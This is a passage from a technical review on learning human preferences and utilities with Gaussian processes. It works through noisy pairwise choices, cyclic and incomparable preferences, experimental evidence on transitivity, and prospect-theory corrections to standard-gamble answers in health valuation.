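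The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage when the analyst wants to know the curve's shape. A concave curve, which bends downwards, means that the respondent avoids risk. With straight lines between the answers, the analyst compares the slopes on either side of each answer, and calls the whole curve concave if it bends downwards at more than about two thirds of them. Suppose the true utility is the concave curve 2x − x², and the analyst asks about 15 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1. Each step between neighbouring answers should then be 0.010 smaller than the last. If each answer has an error with standard deviation 0.01, the errors in three neighbouring answers give this difference an error with standard deviation 0.024. The curve then appears to bend upwards at about a third of the points, so the share that bend downwards is close to the two-thirds threshold. In similar simulations by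 Gu and colleagues, most concave and convex curves looked mixed when straight lines were used. The Gaussian process classified most of them correctly, because it uses all the answers to estimate each bend.

Gu and colleagues also predicted how 22 students rated university courses described by three attributes, such as teaching quality. Their model's mean squared error was 0.0017, compared with 0.0056 for the best fit of an older model. However, they averaged the ratings across students, which removes much of each person's inconsistency. Their model also doesn't force utility to rise as outcomes improve, a constraint they leave to later work.

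### Choices between two options

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, showed how to learn a utility function f from choices alone. They assume that random errors δ_A and δ_B disturb the utilities of A and B when the respondent compares them. The errors are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance σ². The respondent chooses A if f(A) + δ_A > f(B) + δ_B, which is the same as δ_B − δ_A < f(A) − f(B). The difference between the two errors is normal with variance 2σ², so

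$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this a probit model. If two treatments have equal utility, the patient chooses each of them half the time. If A is better by σ, the patient chooses it 76 per cent of the time, and if it is better by 3σ, 98 per cent.

If the patient chooses A in eight of ten comparisons, the gap that makes this result most probable is the one for which Φ equals 0.8. Since Φ(0.84) = 0.8, the gap is 0.84 × √2σ = 1.19σ. With only ten choices, the standard error is about 0.64σ. The two choices of B allow the analyst to estimate the size of the gap. If the patient had chosen A all ten times, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew, and only the prior would keep the estimate finite.

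Choices determine the gap only as a multiple of σ. Multiplying the utilities and the noise by the same positive number leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out for a closely related model. The analyst therefore cannot distinguish a patient with strong preferences who answers carelessly from one with weak preferences who answers carefully. Other kinds of answer can help. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) combines choices and numerical measurements in one Gaussian process model, and *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) adds the respondent's rating of how strong each preference is.

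With numerical answers, a normal prior and normal errors give a normal posterior. With choices, each answer multiplies the prior by a factor Φ, and the product is no longer normal. For example, suppose the gap between A and B has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2σ, and the patient chooses A once. The factor Φ almost eliminates large negative gaps but hardly changes large positive ones, so the posterior has a longer tail on the positive side. Its peak is at 1.08σ and its mean at 1.30σ, and the probability that the gap is negative is 0.20.

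Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. They prove that finding the peak is a convex problem, so the computer cannot stop at a lower peak. In the example, the approximation has a mean of 1.08σ and a standard deviation of 1.46σ, and the probability of a negative gap rises to 0.23. The approximation also gives a simple formula for the marginal likelihood, which the computer maximises to choose σ and the kernel settings. Benavoli and Azzimonti use the approximation only to choose σ and the kernel settings. For the utilities, they sample from the exact posterior, a skewed version of a Gaussian process, which is more accurate.

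The assumed shape of the errors matters most when the respondent makes a large mistake. Many models use Gumbel errors, which replace Φ with the logistic curve. The two curves are similar for moderate gaps, but they differ greatly for large ones. For example, the patient might tick the wrong box and so choose a treatment that is worse by five standard deviations of the combined error. The normal model gives this choice a probability of 1 in 3.5 million, while a logistic model with the same standard deviation gives it 1 in 8,700. One mistake can therefore distort the estimated utilities more under the normal model. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) estimates the shape of the errors together with the preferences, using a mixture of normal distributions. The method kept its gains when the simulated respondents had logistic errors, although it was not given the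 shape of those errors.

Priors other than a Gaussian process can also work with noisy choices. *DT-PBO* (2025) combines the probit model with a decision tree, which divides the options into groups with simple rules. In noisy simulations, the tree found the best option at least as well as Gaussian processes did on all but one test function.

### A cycle of three choices

Suppose the patient chooses treatment A over B, B over C, and C over A. A model without errors gives this cycle probability zero, because the choices would require f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A).

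With errors, let a, b and c be the three utility gaps in units of √2σ: f(A) − f(B), f(B) − f(C) and f(C) − f(A). If each comparison has fresh errors, then

$$P(\text{cycle})=\Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)\,\Phi(c),\qquad a+b+c=0.$$

The logarithm of Φ is concave, so for a fixed sum the product is largest when a, b and c are equal. Since they sum to zero, each must be zero, which means the three treatments have the same utility. The cycle then has probability (1/2)³ = 1/8. If instead A is better than B by σ and B is better than C by σ, then A is better than C by 2σ, and the probability is 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.079 = 0.045. Under this model, a cycle is evidence that the patient is nearly indifferent and answered at random.

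A single cycle is weak evidence for indifference, favouring it over these gaps by a factor of only 2.8. If the patient gives the same cyclic answers five times, the factor grows to about 160, even though an indifferent patient would do this with a probability of only 1 in 33,000. The posterior concentrates on indifference because every other utility function makes these answers even less likely. To treat the cycle as a stable feature of the patient's preferences, the analyst needs a model that does not assume a single utility function.

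The result also depends on the errors being fresh in each comparison. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe another case, in which each option's error stays the same in every comparison. A patient who has misread the leaflet about treatment A, for instance, will misjudge A every time. The patient then compares the same three disturbed utilities throughout, so a cycle again has probability zero, and repeating the comparisons does not reveal the errors. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons of room temperatures with fixed errors of this kind. A model that assumed fresh errors fitted the fixed ones as if they were real preferences and gave too little uncertainty.

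### Learning from other people's answers

One person can answer only a limited number of questions, so analysts often use the answers of earlier respondents as well. Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, describe each person by a list t of features, such as age and region, and model f(t, x), the utility of option x to person t. The covariance is a product of two kernels, one for people and one for items:

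$$\mathrm{Cov}\{f(t,x),f(t',x')\}=k_{\text{user}}(t,t')\,k_{\text{item}}(x,x').$$

If two people have a correlation of 0.9 and two kinds of sushi have a correlation of 0.8, then one person's utility for the first kind and the other person's utility for the second have a correlation of 0.72.

Bonilla and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 Japanese people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. It used features of the sushi, including style, heaviness and price, and of the people, including gender, age and region. The computer learned the kernels from the choices of 50 people, then questioned new people and recommended a kind of sushi after each answer. Averaged over all 5,000 people, its recommendations lost less utility than those of two earlier methods, even after only a few questions. The learned kernels also did better than kernels with default settings.

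The average does not show how the method treats a respondent with unusual preferences. The user kernel depends only on the listed features, so two people with identical features have a correlation of 1 and share one utility function. Suppose earlier respondents chose tuna over squid in 36 of 40 comparisons, and a new respondent with the same features chooses squid in all ten of hers. The combined data contain 14 choices of squid in 50. If the prior has little influence, the model gives her a probability of about 0.28 of choosing squid next time and treats most of her answers as errors, even though they are consistent.

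A small difference in features gives her own answers more influence. Suppose the correlation between her and the earlier respondents is 0.9, and their answers have fixed their utility gap between squid and tuna at −1, in units of the prior standard deviation. Before she answers, her gap has a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she states the gap as a number, with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and says +1 each time. The estimate of her gap is −0.08 after one answer, 0.25 after two and 0.78 after ten. An analyst can allow for such people by adding a person-specific term to the kernel, so that no two people have a correlation of exactly 1.

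Kharroubi (2021), in *Modeling SF-6D Health Utilities*, applies a Gaussian process to standard gambles on health states and lets respondents differ in a single number. Person j's stated utility for state x is

$$y=1-\alpha_j\{1-u(x)\}+\varepsilon,$$

where u is common to everyone, ε is random error and α_j measures how much person j minds ill health. For a state with u = 0.8, a person with α = 1 gives 0.8 on average and one with α = 2 gives 0.6. Apart from error, everyone ranks the states in the same order. If one person consistently finds pain worse than immobility and the others find the reverse, the model has to count the difference as error. A low α could also come from a dislike of gambling with death instead of a tolerance for ill health, and the gambles alone cannot separate the two.

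Kharroubi used the results from 611 British respondents as a prior for a study of 126 people in Lebanon. With this prior, the typical error of the estimated average utilities for the study's 49 health states fell from 0.035 to 0.028. In a sample of 10,000 pairs of states that differed in only one aspect of health, the share in which the healthier state had the lower estimated utility fell from 20 to 10 per cent.

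### Noise that varies between questions

In the probit model, errors are more common when two options are close in utility, but the respondent must still choose one. Benavoli and Azzimonti also describe a model that Luce proposed in 1956, in which the respondent reports no noticeable difference whenever two utilities are within a threshold of each other. If three treatments have utilities of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, and the threshold is 0.03, a patient notices no difference between the first and second, or between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. An analyst who took "no difference" to mean equal utility would find these answers inconsistent.

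A constant σ also implies that the respondent knows every option equally well. Sinaga, Martinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Heteroscedastic Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Informative Noise Distributions*, argue that this assumption fails when people have only partial knowledge. Sinaga's *Preferential Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization with Informative Noise Priors* uses the example of a chemist who easily compares glucose-related molecules but struggles with alcohol-related ones. The remedy is to choose "anchors", options the respondent can judge reliably, and set the noise for every other option according to its distance from them. In tests on simulated functions, this consistently improved on constant noise.

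When A and B have different errors, √(σ_A² + σ_B²) replaces √2σ in the probit formula. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 for familiar treatments and 0.3 for unfamiliar ones. If a respondent prefers one treatment to another in eight choices out of ten, the implied utility gap is 0.12 when both are familiar and 0.36 when both are unfamiliar. An analyst who used 0.1 for both kinds would underestimate the second gap by two thirds. More choices between the same two treatments would not reveal the mistake, because they determine only the ratio of the gap to the noise. The analyst needs separate information about which options the respondent can judge well.

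According to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), answers are least reliable when two options are nearly identical or have too little in common. With a constant noise setting, the assumed reliability keeps rising as the distance between the options grows. One alternative removes the effect of distance, and another makes reliability rise and then fall as the distance grows.

Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, relate the noise to what the respondent has recently experienced. Their program controls the heating in a home and asks how much more one state of the house is worth than another. The answers are numbers with normal errors, so the posterior remains normal, and the program gives each answer its own noise variance. For a question about states x and y, the standard deviation in their simulations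 is

$$0.05+0.05\Bigl[d(x,y)+\min_i\,1.01^{h_i}\{d(x,x_i)+d(y,x_i)\}\Bigr],$$

where d is the distance between two states, x_i is a state the user has experienced and h_i is the number of hours since then. If the user is in state x now and y is one unit away, the standard deviation is 0.05 + 0.05 × (1 + 1) = 0.15. If the user left x 100 hours ago and has experienced nothing more relevant since, it is 0.24. If the most relevant state is the present one, ten units from x and eleven from y, it is 1.15, and the program would need 59 such answers to match the precision of one answer given in state x. The formula reflects the plausible idea that people judge familiar conditions better, but the users were simulated, so the experiments do not show whether real errors follow it.

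Respondents can also say how reliable their answers are. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people compare vibration patterns and report their confidence in each choice, and the Gaussian process model gives more weight to the confident choices. This works only if confident choices are more reliable. The analyst can partly test that by repeating some comparisons, which reveals random errors but not bias.

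## Preferences that no single utility function can represent

Under the probit model, a patient's cycle of three choices is evidence of near-indifference, however often the patient repeats it. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2022) allows for stable cycles by modelling comparisons directly, without a utility function.

### A function of two options

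Let g(A, B) measure how strongly the respondent favours A over B. Chau and colleagues set the probability of choosing A at 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is 0.5 when g = 0 and 0.73 when g = 1. Choosing A over B is the same event as rejecting B for A, so g(A, B) = −g(B, A). Functions with this property are called skew-symmetric. A utility model is the special case g(A, B) = f(A) − f(B), for which

$$g(A,B)+g(B,C)+g(C,A)=0.$$

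The three terms cannot all be positive, so under the model a cycle can arise only by error. Without the utility function, all three terms could equal 1, and the respondent would then make each choice in the cycle 73 per cent of the time.

A Gaussian process prior for g needs a kernel for pairs of options, which gives the covariance between g(A, B) and g(C, D). If f has the ordinary kernel k, the differences f(A) − f(B) have the kernel

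$$k_{\text{rank}}=k(A,C)+k(B,D)-k(A,D)-k(B,C).$$

Chau and colleagues use products in place of sums:

$$k_{\text{gen}}=k(A,C)\,k(B,D)-k(A,D)\,k(B,C).$$

Swapping C and D changes the sign of both kernels, so every function drawn from either prior is skew-symmetric. To see how the kernels differ, suppose that each option has variance 1 under k and that any two options have correlation ρ. Under the ranking kernel, each of the three comparisons in a cycle has variance 2(1 − ρ), and each pair of comparisons has covariance −(1 − ρ). Their sum has variance 6(1 − ρ) − 6(1 − ρ) = 0, so the sum is always zero. Under the general kernel, each variance is 1 − ρ² and each covariance is −ρ(1 − ρ), so the sum has variance 3(1 − ρ)².

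Under the general kernel, similar options are still likely to form a ranking. For three unrelated options, the prior probability that g is positive all the way round a cycle, in either direction, is 0.25, the same as the probability that three coin tosses all match. It falls to 0.09 when ρ = 0.5 and to 0.03 when ρ = 0.8. Chau and colleagues prove that, with a suitable k such as the squared exponential, the general kernel can also approximate any bounded, continuous skew-symmetric function that approaches zero at extreme input values.

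This freedom makes each answer less informative about the others. Suppose the analyst knows that g(A, B) and g(B, C) both equal 1. Under the ranking kernel, g(A, C) must be 2. Under the general kernel with ρ = 0.5, it has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that the respondent favours C over A. In simulations by Chau and colleagues, the ranking kernel predicted better when a single utility function had produced the choices and the analyst had seen few of them. When the items belonged to hidden groups, and the criterion for each choice depended on the two groups involved, only the ranking kernel became much less accurate.

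### Groups of comparable options

A fitted g can also show which options a respondent can compare. Let G be the matrix of g's values for every pair of options. If one utility function explains all the choices, then G = **f1**ᵀ − **1f**ᵀ, where **f** is the vector of utilities and **1** is a vector of ones. Every column of G is a linear combination of **f** and **1**, so G has rank two.

Now suppose the patient can rank several drugs, and can rank several operations, but chooses at random between a drug and an operation. The entries of G for drug-operation pairs are then zero, so G splits into two blocks of rank two and has rank four. With L such groups, the rank is 2L.

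Chau and colleagues use this structure to find the groups. They estimate G with the general kernel and apply a singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into simple patterns and orders them by size. In a table made of separate blocks, each pattern normally involves the options of only one group. Each option's strengths in the 2L largest patterns serve as its coordinates, which a standard clustering algorithm uses to sort the options into groups. The analyst has to supply L. In simulations with 30 items, this method usually recovered the groups better than the same decomposition of the raw results, though the two did about equally well when the data covered most of the pairs.

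### Contests and citations

Chau and colleagues also tested the general kernel on real data. The table gives the proportion of unseen results that each method predicted correctly.

| Data | General kernel | Ranking kernel | Ordinary Gaussian process classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests among 35 chameleons | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Contests among 77 flat lizards | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
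| American football, 19 seasons | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Citations among 1,025 papers | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The general kernel beat the ranking kernel on all four datasets, although the difference was not statistically significant on the lizard data. Chau and colleagues conclude that violations of ranking are probably ubiquitous in real preference data.

The table gives weaker support for this than it seems to. Chau and colleagues present logistic regression as a method that doesn't assume a ranking, but they trained it on every contest in both orders. This forces its weights for the two opponents to be equal and opposite, so it ranks all the competitors by a weighted sum of their features. So a ranking correctly predicts 71 per cent of the chameleon contests and gives the best predictions for football. The ranking kernel's score of 0.51 for the chameleons, barely better than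 tossing a coin, must have causes other than cycles. The citations are even weaker evidence. Papers normally cite earlier ones, so a ranking by date would predict nearly all the citations.

None of these data sets records one person's preferences. Suppose chameleon A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, perhaps because size decides one contest and colour another. This cycle is a fact about the animals, so it needs no correction. But when a patient's choices form a cycle, the analyst has to ask whether the patient would stand by all three choices.

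### Thresholds and conflicting utilities

Benavoli and Azzimonti advise against using the general kernel by default. They think modelling the reason for the inconsistency is more informative and more accurate than assuming that the respondent is simply irrational. One such reason is Luce's threshold, the smallest utility gap that the respondent notices. If the threshold is δ, dividing every utility by δ sets the threshold to 1. Each stated preference then means that a gap is larger than 1, and each report of no difference means that a gap lies between −1 and 1. The posterior is the Gaussian process prior restricted to functions that meet all these conditions.

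The analyst can also test the threshold assumption. If the respondent prefers A to B and B to C, the utilities of A and C are more than 2δ apart, so no fourth option can be within δ of both. No threshold on a single utility could therefore produce the answers of a patient who prefers a low dose of a drug to a medium one, and the medium dose to a high one, but cannot choose between surgery and any of the three doses.

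Several conflicting utilities could. In another of Benavoli and Azzimonti's models, each option has a number of utilities, such as pain relief and convenience, and the respondent prefers A to B only if A is better on every one. If surgery relieves pain best but is the least convenient, it is incomparable with all three doses. With random errors, the probabilities are

$$P(A\succ B)=\prod_i \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i(A)-u_i(B)}{\sigma}\right),\qquad P(\text{incomparable})=1-P(A\succ B)-P(B\succ A).$$

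If A is better than B by σ on one utility and worse by σ on another, the respondent reports that the two are incomparable with probability 0.73. That probability is still 0.5 when A and B are equal on both utilities. A single "I can't choose" is therefore weak evidence of conflict between the utilities, and the analyst needs to look at the pattern of answers across several options.

*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) extends this model to larger sets. The respondent sees several options and keeps all the acceptable ones. Each rejected option must be worse than at least one kept option, but the respondent does not have to say which. This makes the questions easy to answer, though the analyst learns less about any particular pair from each answer about a large set.

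People with conflicting utilities can choose in more than one way. Suppose treatment A scores 9 for relief and 2 for convenience, B scores 2 and 9, and C scores 5 on both. A patient who rejects an option only when another beats it on every utility will keep all three. If a second patient keeps only options that are best on at least one utility, they will reject C, although they would keep it if the only alternative were A or B. The analyst can tell these patients apart by offering the pairs and then all three together.

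When respondents may decline to choose, neither a threshold nor conflicting utilities can produce a cycle of strict preferences without error. When they must choose, conflicting utilities can produce one. Suppose a patient ranks three treatments, from best to worst, as A, B, C for relief; B, C, A for convenience; and C, A, B for cost. If the patient picks the treatment that ranks higher on two of the three criteria, they will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time.

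Benavoli and colleagues argue that respondents with conflicting utilities should be free to call options incomparable. In tests on five engineering data sets, they treated three measured outputs as the utilities of an artificial respondent. Their model predicted 88 to 93 per cent of its answers. The other models had to learn from forced choices. When majority rule settled the conflicts, the best of these models did worse than theirs on four of the five data sets. They also found the correct number of utilities by cross-validation. But the artificial respondent followed exactly the rule the model assumes, so these tests do not show that people choose this way.

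The pattern of one person's answers can favour one of these explanations over plain random error:

| Pattern | Explanation |
|---|---|
| No noticeable difference between neighbours in a series, but a clear preference between its ends | A threshold |
| An option the person cannot rank against A, B or C, despite clearly preferring A to B and B to C | Conflicting utilities |
| The same strict cycle, in the same direction, in every session | A general skew-symmetric g |
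| Different rankings in different sessions, with no cycle within any session | Transitive preferences that change |

Repetition matters most for the strict cycle. If g gives each choice in the cycle a probability of 0.84, five identical cycles are about 2,500 times as probable as they would be if the patient were indifferent.

### Evidence from human choices

The best-known evidence for cycles in human preferences is an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles, and offered each of them every pair from a set of five gambles 20 times. In 2007 dollars, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. The chances of winning differed by 4 percentage points between neighbouring gambles and by 17 between the first and the last. A person who overlooks small differences in probability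 will choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles, which creates a cycle. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, and concluded that people can have cyclic preferences.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object in *Transitivity of Preferences* that majorities can form a cycle even if every choice follows a ranking. Their example is an academic who chooses between two of three meeting places, A, B and C, and always picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the order from nearest to farthest is A, B, C on the first day, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Across the three days, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, although the distances on any one day cannot form a cycle.

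Their own test allows the ranking to vary from one choice to the next. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". However the rankings vary, therefore,

$$P(A\text{ over }B)+P(B\text{ over }C)+P(C\text{ over }A)\le 2.$$

The academic's total is exactly 2. Another person might choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and C over A 30 per cent of the time. This person's majority choices form the ranking A, B, C, but the total is 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

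Six of Tversky's eight participants broke such limits, but only one did so significantly, and a second was borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two more sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of results, two broke the limits significantly, slightly fewer than a 5 per cent test would be expected to flag by chance. However, both came from the same student. Two random false alarms would fall on the same student only about 4 per cent of the time, so this student may be a real exception.

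Passing the test is weak evidence of transitivity, because someone with cyclic preferences can also pass if their choices are noisy. If a person has a stable cyclic preference among three options but chooses in line with it only 65 per cent of the time for each pair, the three probabilities sum to 1.95, which is under the limit of 2. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test detects 77 per cent of violations on average, but they calculated this for choice probabilities outside the limits, so the figure does not apply to cycles inside them.

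Percentages also don't show which answers a person gave together. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts the assumption that a person draws a new ranking for every choice with an alternative in which true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials and random errors disturb the answers. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in two thirds of sessions, and have the reverse cycle in the rest. Every session would contain a cycle, yet the percentages would be identical to those of the academic, who never has one. The analyst has to examine each session as a whole to tell these two people apart.

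Rare cycles do not prove that preferences are transitive either, because people who choose by certain random procedures also make transitive choices among three options with fairly high probability (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012). Even coin tosses produce a cycle only a quarter of the time. In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, a student who tossed a coin would have produced about 50 cycles out of a possible 200 in a set of gambles. Several students came close to this number, and their choices still passed the test.

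Strong, stable cycles therefore seem to be rare when people choose between simple gambles. Preferences that vary but stay transitive can explain most of the data, though other explanations often fit as well. The experiments are weaker evidence about choices such as those between medical treatments, where the options differ in many ways and the person may never have compared them.

### Whether a cycle is an error

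One view is that the analyst should remove cycles, because a decision needs a ranking. A patient with cyclic preferences would prefer another treatment to whichever one they receive. Such a patient could also pay a little to exchange B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with the original treatment and less money. Regenwetter and colleagues add that giving up transitivity would undermine the concept of utility, and with it nearly every theory of choice.

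The opposing view is that cycles contain information. Chau and colleagues suggest that a feature of C may matter in a comparison with A but not in one with B, so the person changes criterion between the choices. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people may not yet know what they want. Someone buying a laptop, for instance, may not know whether it will have to run simulations or only office software. Any ranking the analyst extracts from this buyer would be partly invented. Winkler similarly thought that people have no true probability distribution for the analyst to find.

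The argument about losing money is not decisive, since a person who sees the three exchanges coming can refuse the first. But it also applies, in a weaker form, to people who decline to rank. Suppose a patient finds surgery incomparable with both a good drug and a slightly worse version of it. The patient might exchange the good drug for surgery, and then surgery for the worse drug. Neither exchange goes against a stated preference, but together they leave the patient worse off.

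Much of the disagreement depends on the purpose of the model. To predict the patient's next choice, the analyst should keep a stable cycle, because any ranking gets at least one of the three choices wrong. But an analyst who is choosing for the patient has to break the cycle somewhere, and transitivity doesn't determine where. A utility model breaks it automatically, and where it does so depends on the kernel and on how many times the analyst asked each question. Showing the patient all three choices and asking which one to withdraw is easier to defend. If the patient stands by all three, the analyst has little basis for calling any of them a mistake.

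### Recommendations without a best option

A utility model with random errors can always recommend the option with the highest estimated utility. After a cycle, the top options will be almost tied, which implies that the patient would lose little by choosing any of them. That is poor advice if the cycle reflects strong preferences based on different criteria.

With a threshold δ, the analyst can recommend any option within δ of the best and choose by cost or convenience, because the respondent would not notice the loss of utility.

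When utilities conflict, the analyst can recommend only a set of options. The model removes any option that is worse than some other option on every utility, but the remaining set can be large. If ten options are ranked independently at random on each utility, an average of about three remain with two utilities, five with three and eight with five. Narrowing the set requires weights for the utilities, which the respondent's answers do not supply.

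If the person's ranking changes over time, the analyst should find out what changes it. The academic's best meeting place depends on where she is teaching that day, so a single recommendation for the whole week would be wrong on most days.

Even with a general g, one option may beat every other. If none does, the analyst could recommend the option with the highest average chance of winning, but that average depends on which alternatives are on the list. The analyst could also recommend a lottery over the options. Suppose g(A, B) = 0.5, g(B, C) = 1 and g(C, A) = 1.5, and the patient judges a lottery by its average g. The patient then likes a lottery that chooses A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6 as much as each of the three treatments. Such a lottery always exists, though few patients would want to choose a treatment this way.

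## Systematic bias in answers about preferences

An analyst can detect cycles and incomparable options from the answers, but a distortion that affects every answer in the same way can mislead the analyst while leaving the answers consistent. The standard gamble is open to this problem because its arithmetic assumes that people give a stated probability of 0.7 a weight of exactly 0.7, and many experiments suggest that they don't.

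### A consistent distortion of probability

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979 to describe how people really choose between gambles, replaces each probability p with a weight w(p). Their 1992 version uses

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\{p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\}^{1/\gamma}},$$

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains. The weight is 0.19 when p = 0.1, 0.42 when p = 0.5 and 0.71 when p = 0.9, so people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones.

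Suppose a pain level has a utility of 0.5 for the patient, on a scale where the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0. In a standard gamble, the patient looks for the p at which w(p) = 0.5, and states about 0.65. An analyst who assumes expected utility records that number as the utility.

Asking again only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong value, as with the shared bias b earlier. With the earlier prior for the patient's utility and noise of standard deviation 0.1, 25 answers that average 0.65 give a posterior mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The true utility is more than seven posterior standard deviations from that mean.

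Questions about other pain levels would not reveal the problem either. True utilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 produce answers of 0.27, 0.65 and 0.89, which rise smoothly and are consistent with each other, but can still change a decision. Under the true utilities, a treatment that certainly leads to the middle state is as good as one with equal chances of leading to either of the others. Under the fitted utilities, the first treatment is better, by 0.65 to 0.58.

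Gu and colleagues leave the analyst to choose the theory that turns answers into utilities before applying their Gaussian process. They are sympathetic to the argument for using prospect theory at that stage but do not pursue it. Their intervals therefore do not allow for the possibility that the chosen theory is wrong.

### Equivalent questions with different results

The standard gamble is a probability-equivalent question, because the respondent states a probability. In a certainty-equivalent question, the gamble is fixed and the respondent states which sure outcome is equally good. Under expected utility, the two types of question must give the same utilities. Hershey and Schoemaker found in 1985 that probability-equivalent questions give systematically higher utilities than certainty-equivalent questions.

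In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007) compared five kinds of question. They paid 65 economics students to attend five sessions at least a week apart, with one kind of question in each. The table shows the results for 38 years in a state with moderate pain, some anxiety, and some problems with walking and self-care. In every gamble, the alternative to the prize was death. The utilities were calculated from the median answers, assuming that utility is proportional to years of life.

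| Question | Median answer | Utility under expected utility | Utility under prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance of 38 healthy years equals 38 years in the state? | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| How many years in the state equal that chance of 38 healthy years? | 42 years | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| That chance of how many healthy years equals 38 years in the state? | 46 years | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| What chance of 38 healthy years equals a 0.35 chance of 38 years in the state? | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
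| A 0.35 chance of how many healthy years equals a 0.35 chance of 38 years in the state? | 18 years | 0.47 | 0.47 |

"That chance" was each student's own answer to the first question. A student who followed expected utility would have answered 38 years to the second and third questions. Instead, the answers to the five questions give utilities from 0.47 to 0.87 for the same state.

The answers to the last two questions, which offer no sure outcome, nearly agree under expected utility theory. This fits other evidence that the theory fails mainly when one option is certain. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that it performed well except near certainty, where it failed for about 40 per cent of their subjects.

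Answers can also conflict when the analyst switches from asking for choices to asking for prices. Suppose a person prefers a 0.9 chance of £10 to a 0.1 chance of £90, but asks £7 to give up the first gamble and £12 to give up the second. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. One explanation is scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to whatever is in the same units as the answer. A price is in pounds, so the person gives the £90 more weight when setting a price than when choosing.

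An analyst who collected only choices would conclude that the first gamble is better, and one who collected only prices would conclude that the second is. Neither would see the inconsistency. If a Gaussian process model combines the two sets of answers and treats the conflict as random error, it will estimate that the gambles are about equally good, which neither set supports.

Scale compatibility is hard to correct because its direction is not always clear. In a probability-equivalent question, the respondent could focus on the chance of full health or on the chance of death, and these would bias the answer in opposite directions. Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to limit the effect by inferring each answer from a series of choices.

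### Correcting the answers with prospect theory

One remedy keeps expected utility as the standard for a good decision but does not assume that it describes how people answer questions. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes formulas for correcting the biases in people's answers when the analyst cannot resolve them by talking to the respondent again.

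The formulas correct for loss aversion as well as probability weighting. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more by a factor λ, with a median of 2.25. In a standard gamble, respondents seem to take the sure outcome as their reference point. If it has utility u, the gamble offers a gain of 1 − u or a loss of u, and the respondent is indifferent when

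$$w^{+}(p)\,(1-u)=\lambda\,w^{-}(1-p)\,u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{w^{+}(p)}{w^{+}(p)+\lambda\,w^{-}(1-p)}.$$

Here w⁺ is the weighting function for gains, and w⁻, with γ = 0.69, is the one for losses. The patient who stated a probability of 0.7 for pain level 3 would have a utility of 0.53 after correction for weighting alone, and 0.42 after correction for both biases. The evidence suggests that people take death as the reference point in a certainty-equivalent question. Nothing then counts as a loss, and only the weighting needs correction.

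In the experiment by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, the correction removed the discrepancy between probability-equivalent and certainty-equivalent questions. It worked less well in the later experiment with five questions. The corrected utilities in the last column of the table, calculated with the same published values of γ and λ, still range from 0.44 to 0.70. The certainty-equivalent utilities now tend to be higher, significantly so in three of six comparisons.

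The fourth question gives the worst result. A probability of 0.17 gets a weight of 0.24, which raises the utility to 0.70, far above the others. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that their students overweighted small probabilities less than the published value of γ implies.

Across the two health states and three durations in the experiment, six to nine of the ten pairs of methods differed significantly under expected utility with utility proportional to years. With the published parameter values for prospect theory, four to seven pairs did. With values chosen to fit these students, only one to four did, but this is a weak test because the researchers adjusted four parameters for each student to make five utilities agree.

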